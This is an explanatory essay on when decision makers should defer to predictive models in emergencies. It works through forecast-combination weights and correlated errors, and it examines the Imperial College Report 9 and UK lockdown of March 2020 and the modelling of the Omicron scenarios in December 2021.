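# Deference to predictive models in crises, and what it implies for AI advisors

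## What it means to defer to a model, and why a crisis may change it

A predictive model is a set of equations or a computer program that uses data and assumptions to estimate something nobody can observe yet, such as next month's hospital admissions or the losses on a portfolio of loans. Governments, armed forces, banks and weather services all use such models. Deferring to a model means letting its output replace or outweigh one's own judgement without checking the reasoning behind it. Most people do this every day, for instance when they follow a route on a phone, and usually come to no harm. In an emergency, the consequences of a wrong estimate are more serious, and the model often has less evidence behind it.

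Suppose a new infection is spreading, and a regional health director must decide by six o'clock this evening whether to cancel all planned surgery. Based on the last few winters and a morning of phone calls to hospitals, she estimates that the region will need about 100 intensive-care beds in two weeks. A university team's model predicts 150. Its code is thousands of lines long, and there has been no earlier outbreak of this infection to test it against. Surgery can go ahead if the region needs 100 beds, but not if it needs 150. She cannot check the model's prediction before the deadline.

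### The terms

It matters a good deal whether the 150 is a forecast or a scenario. A forecast describes what to expect, ideally with a probability, such as "a 70% chance of snow tomorrow". A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, without claiming that they will hold, such as "if we go on spending like this, the money runs out on Friday". A letter in Physics Today explains the difference by noting that the course of an epidemic depends on how people behave and what politicians debate, while tomorrow's snow does not. The British government made a similar point about its modelling group's medium-term projections in *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021* (2021): "These are not forecasts or predictions."

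A family that is warned its money will run out on Friday, spends less, and still has money on Saturday has not shown that the scenario was wrong. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) distinguishes two reasons a scenario can miss: the world departed from its assumptions, or the model was wrong even granting them. Only the second counts against the model, and it is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if the assumptions had held.

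Uncertainty also comes in two sorts. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers fed into a model, and a range can show it. If a satnav gives a journey time of 40 minutes, plus or minus five, the five minutes reflect doubt about traffic speeds. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model is the right kind of model, which its own range does not show. If a bridge on the route has closed and the satnav's map still has it open, the journey may take two hours. Comparing several models can reveal some structural uncertainty. One such comparison is the risk ratio, which is the highest risk estimate divided by the lowest when analysts apply several accepted models to the same asset on the same day. If three insurers' models put the yearly flood damage to one house at £300, £500 and £900, the ratio is 3. Even a ratio near 1 does not rule out structural uncertainty, because the models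 may all share the same mistaken assumption.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves true. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten such days. Checking calibration requires verification, the routine comparison of past forecasts with what happened. Daily weather forecasting produces many past forecasts to check, but a new disease has almost none.

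An AI advisor is an AI system that a member of the public or an official asks for a prediction or recommendation before making a decision. For example, a driver might ask a chatbot whether the road home is passable. If the chatbot's answer suggests that there is no danger while an official flood warning is in force, the answer is false reassurance, even if the road never floods.

### Trusting, using, citing and obeying

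Several different attitudes and actions look like deference from outside. If the director cancels surgery the day the model's output arrives, onlookers will probably conclude that she deferred to it, but they may be wrong.

The director may trust the model. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It defines reliance as behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and the director may distrust the model but act on it because she has nothing better. Lee and See call it misuse when people rely on automation and that reliance is unwarranted, and disuse when they reject automation that would have helped.

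She may use the model, meaning its output changes what she decides or how she thinks. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out Carol Weiss's typology of use. In instrumental use, the director puts the model's figure of 150 directly into the bed plan. In conceptual use, the model shifts her concern from beds to nurses. Neither is deference if she has checked the reasoning or if the model influences her only slightly.

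A decision maker can also cite a model without deferring to it. Weiss's typology includes tactical use, for strategic and symbolic purposes, and the William T. Grant Foundation's *Using Research* describes "political uses", in which decision makers have settled their position before they turn to the research. If the director made up her mind on Tuesday and cited the model on Thursday, the model had no influence, though the press release would read the same as if she had deferred to it. A fair test is whether she would have decided otherwise if the model had given 90.

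The director may also obey the model without believing it. A delivery driver whose employer insists on the satnav's route will follow it even when he is sure it is slower. Likewise, if a ministry rule stops surgery whenever the model's forecast passes 140 beds, the director may cancel every operation while still believing the figure will be 100. In that case the people who wrote the rule deferred to the model, and they did so in advance.

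### How much weight a model deserves

The standard measure of influence is the weight of advice: the final estimate minus the first estimate, divided by the advice minus the first estimate. If the director starts at 100, sees 150 and ends at 140, the weight is 40/50, or 0.8. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model and 1 means that she adopted its figure. (In experiments, the average is nearer 0.4.)

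What should the weight be? Call the typical size of the director's own error *s* and that of the model's error *m*. Assume that neither estimate leans systematically high or low, and that the two errors are independent. If she puts weight *w* on the model, the variance of her combined estimate (the average squared error) is

(1 − w)² s² + w² m²

and this is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + m²).

In words, the best weight on the model is one's own variance divided by the sum of both variances. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on the subject, traces such weights to Bates and Granger in 1969. With errors in beds, the formula gives:

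| Situation | Own error | Model's error | Best weight on the model | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 5 | 100/125 = 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Crisis, the model holds up fairly well | 30 | 10 | 900/1,000 = 0.9 | 9.5 |
| Crisis, the model does badly too | 30 | 30 | 900/1,800 = 0.5 | 21 |

So a crisis can justify more deference or less, depending on whose errors grow faster. The director's error triples in both crises. The right weight on the model rises from 0.8 to 0.9 when the model's error only doubles, and falls to 0.5 when it grows sixfold. If the model's error had also tripled, from 5 to 15, the weight would have stayed at 0.8. A model based on well-tested physical laws may stay accurate in conditions that no official has lived through, while one tuned to quiet years may not.

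In the milder crisis, the director should lean on the model more than she does in calm times, but the last column of the table shows that she should be about half as sure of the result. A high weight reflects only the model's relative quality, so its answer may still be poor.

She does not know *s* and *m*. In calm times she can estimate them roughly by checking past forecasts against outcomes. Without a record she must guess, and errors in guessed weights are one reason plain averages are so hard to beat in the literature that *Forecast combinations* covers. If she cannot tell which estimate is worse, a weight of 0.5 is reasonable. The gap between the estimates is a crude check on her guesses. With independent errors of 30 and 10 beds, it should typically be about 32 beds, the square root of 900 + 100. A gap of 50 would be unremarkable, but a gap of 200 would mean that at least one estimate's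 error is much larger than she supposed.

The number of beds she should prepare depends on more than her best estimate, because running short is far worse than leaving some idle. In the severe crisis, she should expect to need 125 beds, halfway between the two figures. If errors follow a bell curve and she wants a 90% chance of having enough, she should prepare about 152. That almost exactly matches the model's figure, so an observer could easily mistake her precaution for deference, even though she gave the model only half the weight.

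### When errors are shared or biased

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The director and the modellers may have read the same early reports from the same hospitals. If their errors have correlation *r* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for errors that move in lockstep), the best weight becomes

w = (s² − r s m) / (s² + m² − 2 r s m).

In the severe crisis, where each estimate has an error of 30 beds, the best weight is still 0.5 whatever the correlation, but combining the estimates helps less as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.8, the combined error is 28 beds, compared with 21 if the errors were uncorrelated and 30 for either estimate alone. Adding more models of the same kind helps little. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) gives the variance of an average of *n* equally good, equally correlated estimates as s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. Her error therefore stays above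 about 27 beds however many models she adds, and twenty models that agree may be worth little more than one.

In the milder crisis, with errors of 30 and 10, the weight on the model reaches 1 when the correlation is one third. At higher correlations, the formula gives her own estimate a negative weight. A negative weight can make sense if she and the model tend to overshoot together and she overshoots more, because an estimate of hers far above the model's then suggests that the model's is too high as well. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine*, report that forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which here would mean adopting the model's estimate.

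That result bears on preemptionism, the view that a reliable authority's verdict should replace your own reasons instead of joining them, which Lange (2025) discusses in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Its main support is the track-record argument: if the authority regularly does better than you, adding your own weaker evidence can only make the answer worse. This is true when your errors overlap enough with the authority's, but if they are independent, even an estimate with three times the model's typical error should get a tenth of the weight. Lange rejects preemptionism in favour of a "total evidence" view, which treats the model's output as one reason among others. That seems right for anyone who has information the model lacks.

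People can make serious errors when they overlook the evidence they share with a model. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%, and if both do so independently, it is 83%. But if both flags come from reading the same X-ray in the same way, the second adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who counts the flags as independent will then treat a lot of healthy people. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. In their model, when the overlap is moderate and the AI system is weak, a person who makes this mistake does better without the AI's advice, even though the advice is informative.

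The director can also create an overlap. If she sees the model's figure of 150 before settling on her own, she may drift to 125 and think of that as her independent view. Averaging the two then gives 137.5, which effectively gives the model a weight of 0.75 when 0.5 was best. She should write down her own figure before looking at the model's.

Bias, a constant error in one direction, does a different kind of damage. Averaging reduces random error, as Yaniv et al. (2012) point out, but the average settles on the truth only if the bias is small or zero. Suppose that the model's random error is 10 beds, as its published range indicates, and that a wrong assumption about how the infection spreads also makes it 30 beds too high. A director who knows only the range will give it a weight of 0.9 and end up with a typical error of about 29, when ignoring the model would have left her at 30. The right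 weight was 0.47. This is how structural uncertainty leads people to defer too much: the range that a model reports is often the only measure of *m* to hand, and it leaves out the part that matters most. (The same goes for officials who underrate their own errors, only then the result is too little deference.)

Is there a weight that is safe when the model's quality is itself in doubt? Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, take a decision maker who knows how reliable she is but not how closely the model follows the truth. They ask when she can give it some weight and be sure of doing no worse, on average, than by ignoring it. If the two sets of errors are independent, or tend to go in opposite directions, she need only believe that the model tracks the truth by some minimum amount. If the errors go together, the condition is much stricter:

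γ < δ × (the share of the variance in her own signal that is noise).

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two errors (covariance measures how much two quantities move together), and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's output and the truth. δ must be more than twice γ if half the variance in her signal is noise, and more than ten times γ if a tenth is. So relying on a model that may share one's mistakes is safe only if the model is good and one's own judgement is poor.

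Lange's conditions for withholding or revisiting deference are easier to apply than these calculations, which nobody will do at five in the afternoon. The conditions are that the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, that there are signs of bias or recurring error, that a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or that the user has evidence the system may not have used. A new infection meets the first condition almost by definition. This gives the director a reason to examine the 150 more closely, but hardly a reason to prefer her own 100, which is also based on ordinary winters.

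### Questions to ask of any case

Six questions help to sort out what happened when people acted on a model in an emergency, and whether they were right to.

1. What was the model's output, and was it a forecast or a scenario?
2. What uncertainty did the modellers attach to it, and did that cover the structure of the model or only its parameters?
3. Who relied on it, and did they trust it, use it, cite it or obey it?
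4. What reached the public? A range and a list of assumptions can turn into a single number somewhere between a technical paper and a headline.
5. What happened afterwards and, for a scenario, did the assumptions hold?
6. Was the reliance reasonable at the time? The answer depends on what people knew or could have found out that day, including how good their own judgement was likely to be. A bad outcome does not settle it, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Nor does a good one: an official who ignored a sound model and got away with it still deferred too little.

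## The Imperial College model and the UK lockdown of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a study of how the new coronavirus might affect Great Britain and the United States. It projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything about the virus. A week later, the government ordered people to stay at home. Many people have since concluded that ministers deferred to a computer model. The record of those weeks partly supports this, but it also shows that officials gave the modellers' figures too little weight for most of a month.

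### How the model worked

The study was Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the team, had spent years simulating influenza pandemics, and the team adapted the model, later named CovidSim, from one he had used for that work. The model worked in five steps.

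1. Build a population. The program places simulated people on a map according to real population density. It groups them into households using census data, then assigns them to schools and workplaces using data on class sizes, workplace sizes and commuting distances.
2. Spread the infection. An infectious person can infect others in the same household, school or workplace, or people met at random in the community. About a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. The team assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others on average at the start, before anyone was immune or took precautions. This is the basic reproduction number, R0. The value came from the early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan, and the team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6.
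3. Make people ill. The team assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care, that 30% of those would need intensive care, and that half of the intensive-care patients would die. Overall, 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. The average conceals an enormous spread, from 0.002% of children under ten to 9.3% of people over eighty.
4. Fix the date. Each run starts in early January with a growing number of imported infections. The team adjusted that number until the simulated epidemic matched the deaths on record by 14 March.
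5. Switch measures on and off. Each measure is a change in contact rates plus a guess about compliance. Under case isolation, for instance, 70% of households comply, and people with symptoms stay at home for a week and cut their outside contacts by 75%. General distancing and school closure begin when intensive-care units diagnose a set number of cases. In some runs they stop when weekly cases fall below a second threshold, and start again if cases climb back.

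### What Report 9 projected

Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but lets it run, so that immunity builds up. Suppression pushes the reproduction number below 1, so that cases shrink, and has to continue in some form until there is a vaccine. These were the main results for Great Britain with R0 at 2.4, where the suppression rows count deaths over two years:

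| Policy | Deaths | Peak need for intensive care, relative to about 5,000 beds |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | over 30 times |
| Best three-month mitigation (case isolation, household quarantine, distancing by over-70s) | about 250,000 | at least 8 times |
| Suppression with schools open, starting at 100 intensive-care cases a week | 87,000 | 2.2 times |
| Suppression with schools closed and household quarantine, starting at 100 cases a week | 13,000 | 0.4 times |
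| The same, starting at 400 cases a week | 39,000 | about equal |

The largest number needs surprisingly little of the machinery. In the simplest epidemic models, the share *z* of the population that eventually catches the infection satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z).

With R0 at 2.4, *z* is about 0.88. Multiplying that by 65 million people and a fatality rate of 0.9% gives roughly 515,000 deaths. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation infected only 81% of the population. But in his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) reports that the team later switched to a much simpler model and got almost identical results for the UK. The simulated households and schools were useful for comparing measures such as household quarantine and school closure.

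In one of those comparisons, three months of case isolation and household quarantine cut total deaths by 31%, but adding distancing by the whole population for the same three months, starting early, cut them by only 13%. The stricter package left most people uninfected, so the epidemic came back when the measures ended. Strict measures therefore look worse to anyone who assumes that measures must stop after three months, which mattered a good deal in the weeks before the report came out.

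Everything in the table is a scenario. Ferguson and colleagues called the absence of any control measures or spontaneous change in behaviour "unlikely". They noted "very large uncertainties" about transmission, how well the policies would work and how far people would protect themselves unprompted. They also stressed that suppression might not succeed in the long run.

The headline numbers reflected much less of this uncertainty. Varying R0 gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths if no action was taken. The team did not apply the interval around the fatality rate to the projected deaths, although the calculation is easy because deaths rise in proportion to that rate. Doing so turns 510,000 into a range of about 230,000 to 790,000. Ferguson concedes that they could have spelled out the scaling. These ranges cover only parameter uncertainty. The model also left out voluntary caution, care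 homes, and any rise in the death rate if hospitals collapsed, and it treated children as being as easy to infect as adults.

Ferguson and colleagues set ethics and economics aside at the outset of Report 9, but still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". The next day, Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* (2020) reported that 510,000 Britons and 2.2 million Americans were at risk of death "if extreme action isn't taken". But the 510,000 figure assumed that people took no action at all, and Report 9 projected about 250,000 deaths under measures well short of extreme. The charts may have encouraged this error. *The coronavirus response*, a critical study of the models behind UK policy, describes their "without-and-with interventions" format, in which the do-nothing curve dwarfs the rest.

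### From the first estimates to the lockdown

The government took its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which received modelling from a second committee, SPI-M. Several university teams would work on the same question separately, compare their answers, and agree a consensus statement. Ferguson described this process to MPs in June 2020, in evidence that appears in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). He said that teams were finishing papers at two in the morning and that comparing independent results was the only quality control there was time for.

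Imperial's first estimate of the fatality rate reached these committees in the week of 10 February. It depended on a lucky source of data, health authorities' tests of everybody on twelve flights that had taken foreigners home from Wuhan around the start of the month. The share who tested positive suggested that China's official count included only one infection in nineteen, which brought the estimated fatality rate down from 18% of known cases to 0.8–0.9% of all infections. Some committee members doubted that one group's estimate was reliable or would apply to Britain. SPI-M's consensus statement of 17 February left the number out and called such estimates "difficult". SAGE did not accept 1% for planning until the last week of February, and signed off the details in March.

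On 25 February Imperial gave SAGE a paper on packages of measures, some strict enough to push the reproduction number below 1. Imperial warned in the paper that overly effective measures would "merely push all transmission to the period after they are lifted". Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, worried that the health service would then face the epidemic in winter. For the next two weeks SAGE asked the modellers for ways to flatten the peak without causing a second one, which effectively ruled out suppression.

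On 3 March SAGE saw projections of hospital demand and deaths for the first time, from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. The two teams largely agreed. According to a summary paper, demand in the reasonable worst case would far exceed supply whatever the mitigation. SAGE recorded in its minutes that the real infection and fatality rates would probably be lower than in that case. Ferguson disagreed, and had told the committee more than once that a 1% fatality rate was the likely value rather than a worst case.

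Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial, broke with the general approach and argued for suppression in a paper of 9 March, which SPI-M discussed two days later. In his model, people frightened by a collapsing health service would stay at home voluntarily, which would prolong the epidemic for as long as 18 months, while the fatality rate would rise four- or fivefold for lack of hospital care. He estimated between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. Ferguson thought the ideas plausible but the details hard to defend, and did not believe that epidemics lasted so long. Both men made reasonable points, but Riley's result was useful for judging the uncertainty because two changes to the model's structure had produced a far wider range than Report 9 got by varying R0.

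By then Ferguson had begun to doubt that officials believed the numbers. At SAGE on 10 March he asked Downing Street staff whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. Three days later he asked health service representatives whether it could cope with any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no, for the first time on the record. On 14 March his team made slides comparing mitigation with suppression, which he believes ministers saw the next morning. SAGE moved towards rapid, more intensive measures on 16 March, and Imperial released Report 9 at 5 p.m. that day. The government also announced new restrictions that day, and on 18 March it announced that schools would close. The lockdown followed on 23 March.

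### Did one model cause it?

*When is Lockdown Justified?* (White, van Basshuysen and Frisch, 2021), a philosophical defence of the decision, gives Report 9 a large role. It dates the key shift in SAGE's thinking to 18 March, two days after the report came out, and names the report as one of two new pieces of evidence behind the shift. Ferguson puts the turning point on 13 March and maintains that the government had in essence decided by 15 March, before the report was published. If his dates are right, the published report cannot have caused the change of strategy. But the modelling may still have contributed, because the slides his team made for ministers drew on the same work.

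Other evidence supported the same conclusion. The health service had said that it could not cope, and Italy's hospitals were close to collapse. New figures from intensive-care units suggested that the British epidemic was much further along than the advisers had thought. The London School had its own model, later published in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020). Matt Keeling told MPs that his team at Warwick had built another model specifically for Covid and had also projected up to 500,000 deaths in an uncontrolled outbreak.

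This agreement was weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would have been, because the models shared inputs. Imperial and the London School both thought the epidemic was doubling about every 4.3 days, an estimate that relied on data from abroad. Ferguson later estimated that it had doubled about every 3.3 days at its fastest. Over a week, that is the difference between infections growing threefold and more than fourfold. None of the models that SPI-M used before the lockdown represented care homes, where Ferguson estimated that roughly half of the first wave's deaths occurred.

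Ferguson told MPs that the speed of growth, the fatality rate and the health service's inability to cope made the case for lockdown, "not the models per se". He has an interest in saying so. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M, had less of one, since he regarded lockdown as a panic measure and wanted it to be short. He largely agreed with Ferguson, and said the key driver was "simply the doubling time". The line between the models and these numbers is not quite so clear, because the fatality rate came from a statistical model that made some bold assumptions about tests on aeroplane passengers. Still, both accounts emphasise two or three numbers that an official could grasp and question, rather than the simulated towns.

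A fairer test is whether officials would have decided otherwise if the model had given a different answer. If both the fatality rate and the need for hospital care had been a third of what the team assumed, more than 80,000 people would still have died under the best mitigation strategy, and peak demand for intensive-care beds would still have been nearly three times the supply. Even an error that large would probably not have made mitigation acceptable, so officials had good reason to rely on Report 9 for that one conclusion.

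The case for relying on the model's finer detail was much weaker. Its treatment of children probably exaggerated the benefit of closing schools, as Ferguson now accepts, at least for primary schools. SAGE's advice on closure came with serious caveats, and nearly every other European government had already closed its schools, so Report 9 was one of several influences even on that decision. Ministers also did not simply carry out the report's recommendations. Ferguson and colleagues never modelled a stay-at-home order, and in their strictest package most people still went to work. That package was closer to what the government announced between 16 and 20 March than to what it imposed on the 23rd.

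When the government put *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* on its website, it attached a warning that the paper was the best assessment of the evidence at the time of writing. Readers could infer from this that the estimates might change, but not which ones were weakly supported.

### Too much deference, in both directions

The House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021), a joint report by the health and science select committees, criticised the delay in locking down. In their announcement, reproduced by the blogger obiterj (2021) in *coronavirus lessons learned*, the committees call the late lockdown a "serious error" that should have been challenged. On this view, ministers should have questioned the advice to wait instead of following it. By contrast, Cooper, Dimitriou and Arandjelović (2021), in *How Good is the Science That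 Informs Government Policy?*, argue that the government and the public accepted a badly made model's catastrophic predictions, and therefore accepted a lockdown that people would otherwise have resisted.

Both can be partly right, because they are about different weeks and different kinds of deference. The delay in late February and early March came mostly from assumptions around the models. One was that measures would be temporary, which made strict ones look self-defeating. Another, according to Keeling, was that the public would not tolerate a lockdown for more than four or five weeks. (Nicholas Davies of the London School replied that his team's model did not assume this and included lockdowns of two to four months.) Both assumptions were made at the start rather than produced by a simulation, and the results then seemed to confirm that waiting was sensible.

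In the same weeks, the advisers clearly showed too little deference to another estimate. In mid-February they had a fatality estimate that has proved fairly accurate, but they were slow to use it. Ferguson suspects that the label "reasonable worst case" was partly to blame, because it led officials to assume that the truth would be milder. If so, people underreacted because they mistook a central estimate for an extreme one. He told MPs in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the final death toll, and the Covid Inquiry later estimated that it would have prevented about 23,000 deaths.

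Sweden complicates the second complaint. Johan Giesecke, its former state epidemiologist, told the same committee that modellers and epidemiologists had too much power early on in both countries. He said, admitting some exaggeration, that political decisions in Sweden went to the public health agency and the government "just signed the paper". The agency advised keeping schools open, so heavy deference to scientists did not necessarily lead to a lockdown.

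### Why the death toll cannot test the no-action figure

By 10 June 2020 the official UK death toll was just over 40,000, less than a tenth of 510,000. The gap does not measure the model's error, because the 510,000 was a projection for a country that changed nothing, and the UK had shut its schools and told people to stay at home. If doing nothing would have killed 510,000 people, the restrictions and people's own caution saved about 470,000 lives, but if it would have killed 60,000, they saved about 20,000. The death toll alone can't show which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

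Checking the model's assumptions separately gives better evidence. Later studies, several of which used antibody surveys to count infections, put the first-wave fatality rate in England or the UK at between 0.9% and about 1.6%, depending mainly on whether they included care-home deaths. Imperial's 0.9% was therefore accurate or slightly low. The team assumed an R0 of 2.4, but it turned out to be nearer 3, so they underestimated how fast the virus would spread. They overestimated the need for hospital care, since about 3% of infected people needed it rather than the assumed 4.4%, and intensive-care stays were shorter than expected.

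The model's remaining assumption was that nobody would become more careful as deaths rose, and data from other countries help a little in testing it. Cooper and colleagues point to Sweden, which had about 4.2 deaths per 10,000 people by the end of May 2020, compared with 7.0 in England. They suggest that only a small part of the population was ever at high risk. But Giesecke told MPs that Swedes had cut their social contacts by about 70% because the government asked them to. Sweden is therefore good evidence that people will change their behaviour without police enforcement, so we can learn little from it about what happens when they don't.

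Ferguson's preferred comparison is Bulgaria, which had largely lifted its restrictions by autumn 2020. Excess deaths that November and December came to about 0.25% of the population, and a second wave in the spring added another 0.2%. The same rates in Great Britain would mean roughly 290,000 deaths across the two waves. This isn't a clean test either, because the second wave involved a more transmissible variant and Bulgaria's health system and population differ from Britain's. But it does make a toll in the hundreds of thousands hard to dismiss.

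Ferguson also made a forecast that people could check directly. On 25 March, with the lockdown in place, he told MPs that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Within three months the toll was twice that. He blamed the failure to protect care homes and the number of infections already in the country, which the team had badly underestimated. For critics, this is a better example of a mistaken Imperial prediction than the 510,000, although it was too optimistic.

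### Acting on a weakly tested model

Cooper and colleagues say that none of their criticisms depends on hindsight. Their central criticism is that Ferguson's team set many parameters by hand without validating them, then tested how sensitive the results were to only a few. Their main example is R0, which came from the first 425 recorded cases in Wuhan. They argue that British or other European data would have been a sounder starting point, because Wuhan has different households, habits and weather. They also object that the model barely allowed for some people having far more contacts than others. An epidemic reaches people with many contacts first, so an estimate of spread based on those already infected will be too high for everyone else. They conclude that modellers should not make up a parameter that the data cannot support and base policy recommendations on the result.

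Some of this criticism is right. Ferguson accepts that the team did too little sensitivity analysis, which he blames on a slow program and a lack of time. The objection about contacts is also valid, because it concerns the model's structure, and varying R0 between 2.0 and 2.6 does not address it. The Wuhan example is weaker. Ferguson describes British surveillance before 16 March as far from adequate, and the usable data that arrived later implied a higher R0, so a better-founded choice would have made the projections somewhat more severe.

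White and colleagues reply that these critics are judging the model against the wrong standard. A model can be too crude to predict a death toll to the nearest 100,000 and still be good enough to show that hospitals will need many times more beds than they have. The parameters were educated guesses by people with experience of earlier epidemics, and policymakers needed only an order of magnitude from them. This seems correct, and the threefold margin in the hospital figures supports it. But a result accurate only to an order of magnitude cannot settle whether to close primary schools.

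Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argue, as White and colleagues summarize them, that officials must treat freedom as the default and need stronger evidence for greater impositions. In this account, confining an entire population is about as great an imposition as there is, and the evidence in March 2020 was thin. They compare the lockdown to holding a suspect for a long time without enough evidence to convict.

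White and colleagues accept the principle for ordinary times. They make an exception when normal behaviour puts others at unreasonable risk and waiting for better evidence would mean losing the chance to act. They illustrate the first condition with an example from Brennan's own earlier work, in which astronauts return from an unexplored planet, possibly infected, and refuse quarantine. Brennan thought the state could confine them, although nobody knew whether they carried anything. For the second, they argue that the comparison with the suspect supports an initial lockdown, because the police may hold someone for 24 hours while they look for evidence.

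A rough calculation shows that even weak evidence can justify acting. Suppose an official gave Report 9 only a one-in-five chance of being about right, and assumed that otherwise a lockdown would save nobody. Report 9 projected 39,000 deaths if suppression started late and 250,000 under the best mitigation. One fifth of the difference is about 42,000 expected deaths avoided, a very large benefit even though the official thinks the model is probably wrong. Waiting for the model to pass proper tests would have taken weeks, while infections doubled every three or four days.

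But this calculation leaves out the harm done by the lockdown itself. Whether 42,000 expected deaths justify a lockdown depends on that harm, and the evidence about it was much poorer. White and colleagues argue that businesses were already losing customers, that the state could reduce the harm with loans and benefits, and that it could lift the restrictions if they proved too damaging. They confine the argument to rich countries for this reason. The argument depends heavily on the last point, which is hard to reconcile with Report 9, in which distancing had to be in force for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months or more later. Ferguson told MPs that there was no point in accepting the harm of a lockdown only to go back to normal, and that choosing it meant committing to a very long-term strategy. An official who thought of the 23 March lockdown as a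 measure for a few weeks while evidence was gathered had not understood the model's main finding.

The emergency argument can still justify the first weeks, when delay was harmful and the measures could at least be stopped. It does not excuse a government from assessing the harms of its measures once the immediate danger has passed, and White and colleagues agree that officials had a continuing duty to gather evidence on those harms. Woolhouse, who had supported the lockdown, told MPs on 10 June that he had yet to see a thorough analysis of them.

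## Omicron scenarios, the Covid Inquiry's 23,000 deaths and public trust

By December 2021 British modellers had almost two years of data, models refitted to several waves of infection, and daily test results from the whole country. When the Omicron variant arrived from southern Africa, ministers again had to decide whether to restrict people's lives before hospitals filled up. This time they held back, and deaths stayed far below the range the modellers had given them.

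### The scenarios

England was then under Plan B, a fairly light set of rules dating from 8 December. People worked from home where they could, wore masks in most indoor public places and showed a Covid pass at some venues. On 15 December SPI-M-O (2021), the working group of the government's modelling committee, agreed a statement on where Omicron might lead. Infections were doubling about every two days. The group drew on models from Warwick and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and gave these ranges for the peak in England:

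| Policy | Infections a day | Hospital admissions a day | Deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B continues | 600,000 to 2 million | 3,000 to 10,000 | 600 to 6,000 |
| Return to "Step 2" rules | 400,000 to 1.5 million | 3,000 to 7,000 | 500 to 3,000 |
| Return to stricter "Step 1" rules | 200,000 to 1 million | 1,500 to 5,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

(The steps were stages in the lifting of the previous winter's lockdown. The Step 1 figures cover only the weeks with the rules in force, and the group warned that a larger wave might follow.)

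The government kept to Plan B. In *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell (2024) report that deaths peaked at 202 a day, averaged over a week. That is about a third of the 600 at the bottom of the range and about a thirtieth of the top. An MP later quoted a peak of about 285, using a different count, which is still less than half of 600.

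Directly above its table, SPI-M-O gave the usual warning that the figures were not forecasts or predictions. It called them imprecise and listed what it did not know, including how severe Omicron was and how well vaccines would work against it. But elsewhere in the statement it attached probabilities. The group was "almost certain", which its key defines as 95% to 100%, that infections would peak far above the January 2021 level without measures beyond Plan B. It also thought admissions on the scale of its scenarios would almost certainly put unsustainable pressure on hospitals. A reader could understandably have mistaken the whole document for a forecast.

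The wording became slightly more definite as officials passed it on. SPI-M-O had written that the Plan B scenarios "generally" led to a peak of at least 3,000 admissions a day. In SAGE's minutes (*SAGE 99 Minute*), this became "modelling indicates a peak of at least 3,000". In a briefing later released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), sticking to Plan B "would mean" 600 to 6,000 deaths a day. Both documents still mentioned the uncertainties. More of the uncertainty was lost in public. *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, a commentary for the Institute for Government think tank, cleared the modellers of deliberate exaggeration but accepted that journalists, and sometimes government spinners, had passed off worst cases as straightforward predictions.

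In early 2020, by Ferguson's account, officials had made the opposite mistake, and treated a central estimate as a worst case.

### The modellers' defence

Graham Medley, the epidemiologist who chaired the modelling committee, defended the scenarios on Twitter on 18 December against Fraser Nelson, the editor of the Spectator. Nelson, in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee*, asked why the modellers had not offered ministers a scenario in which Omicron was mild. Analysts at JP Morgan had lowered the severity assumed in the London School's study, in line with early South African reports, and found that Covid patients would fill a third as many beds at the end of January as at the peak a year before. Medley answered, "We generally model what we are asked to model." He added that decision makers were generally interested only in situations that called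 for a decision. Nelson took this to mean that ministers were seeing only the scenarios that pointed towards lockdown.

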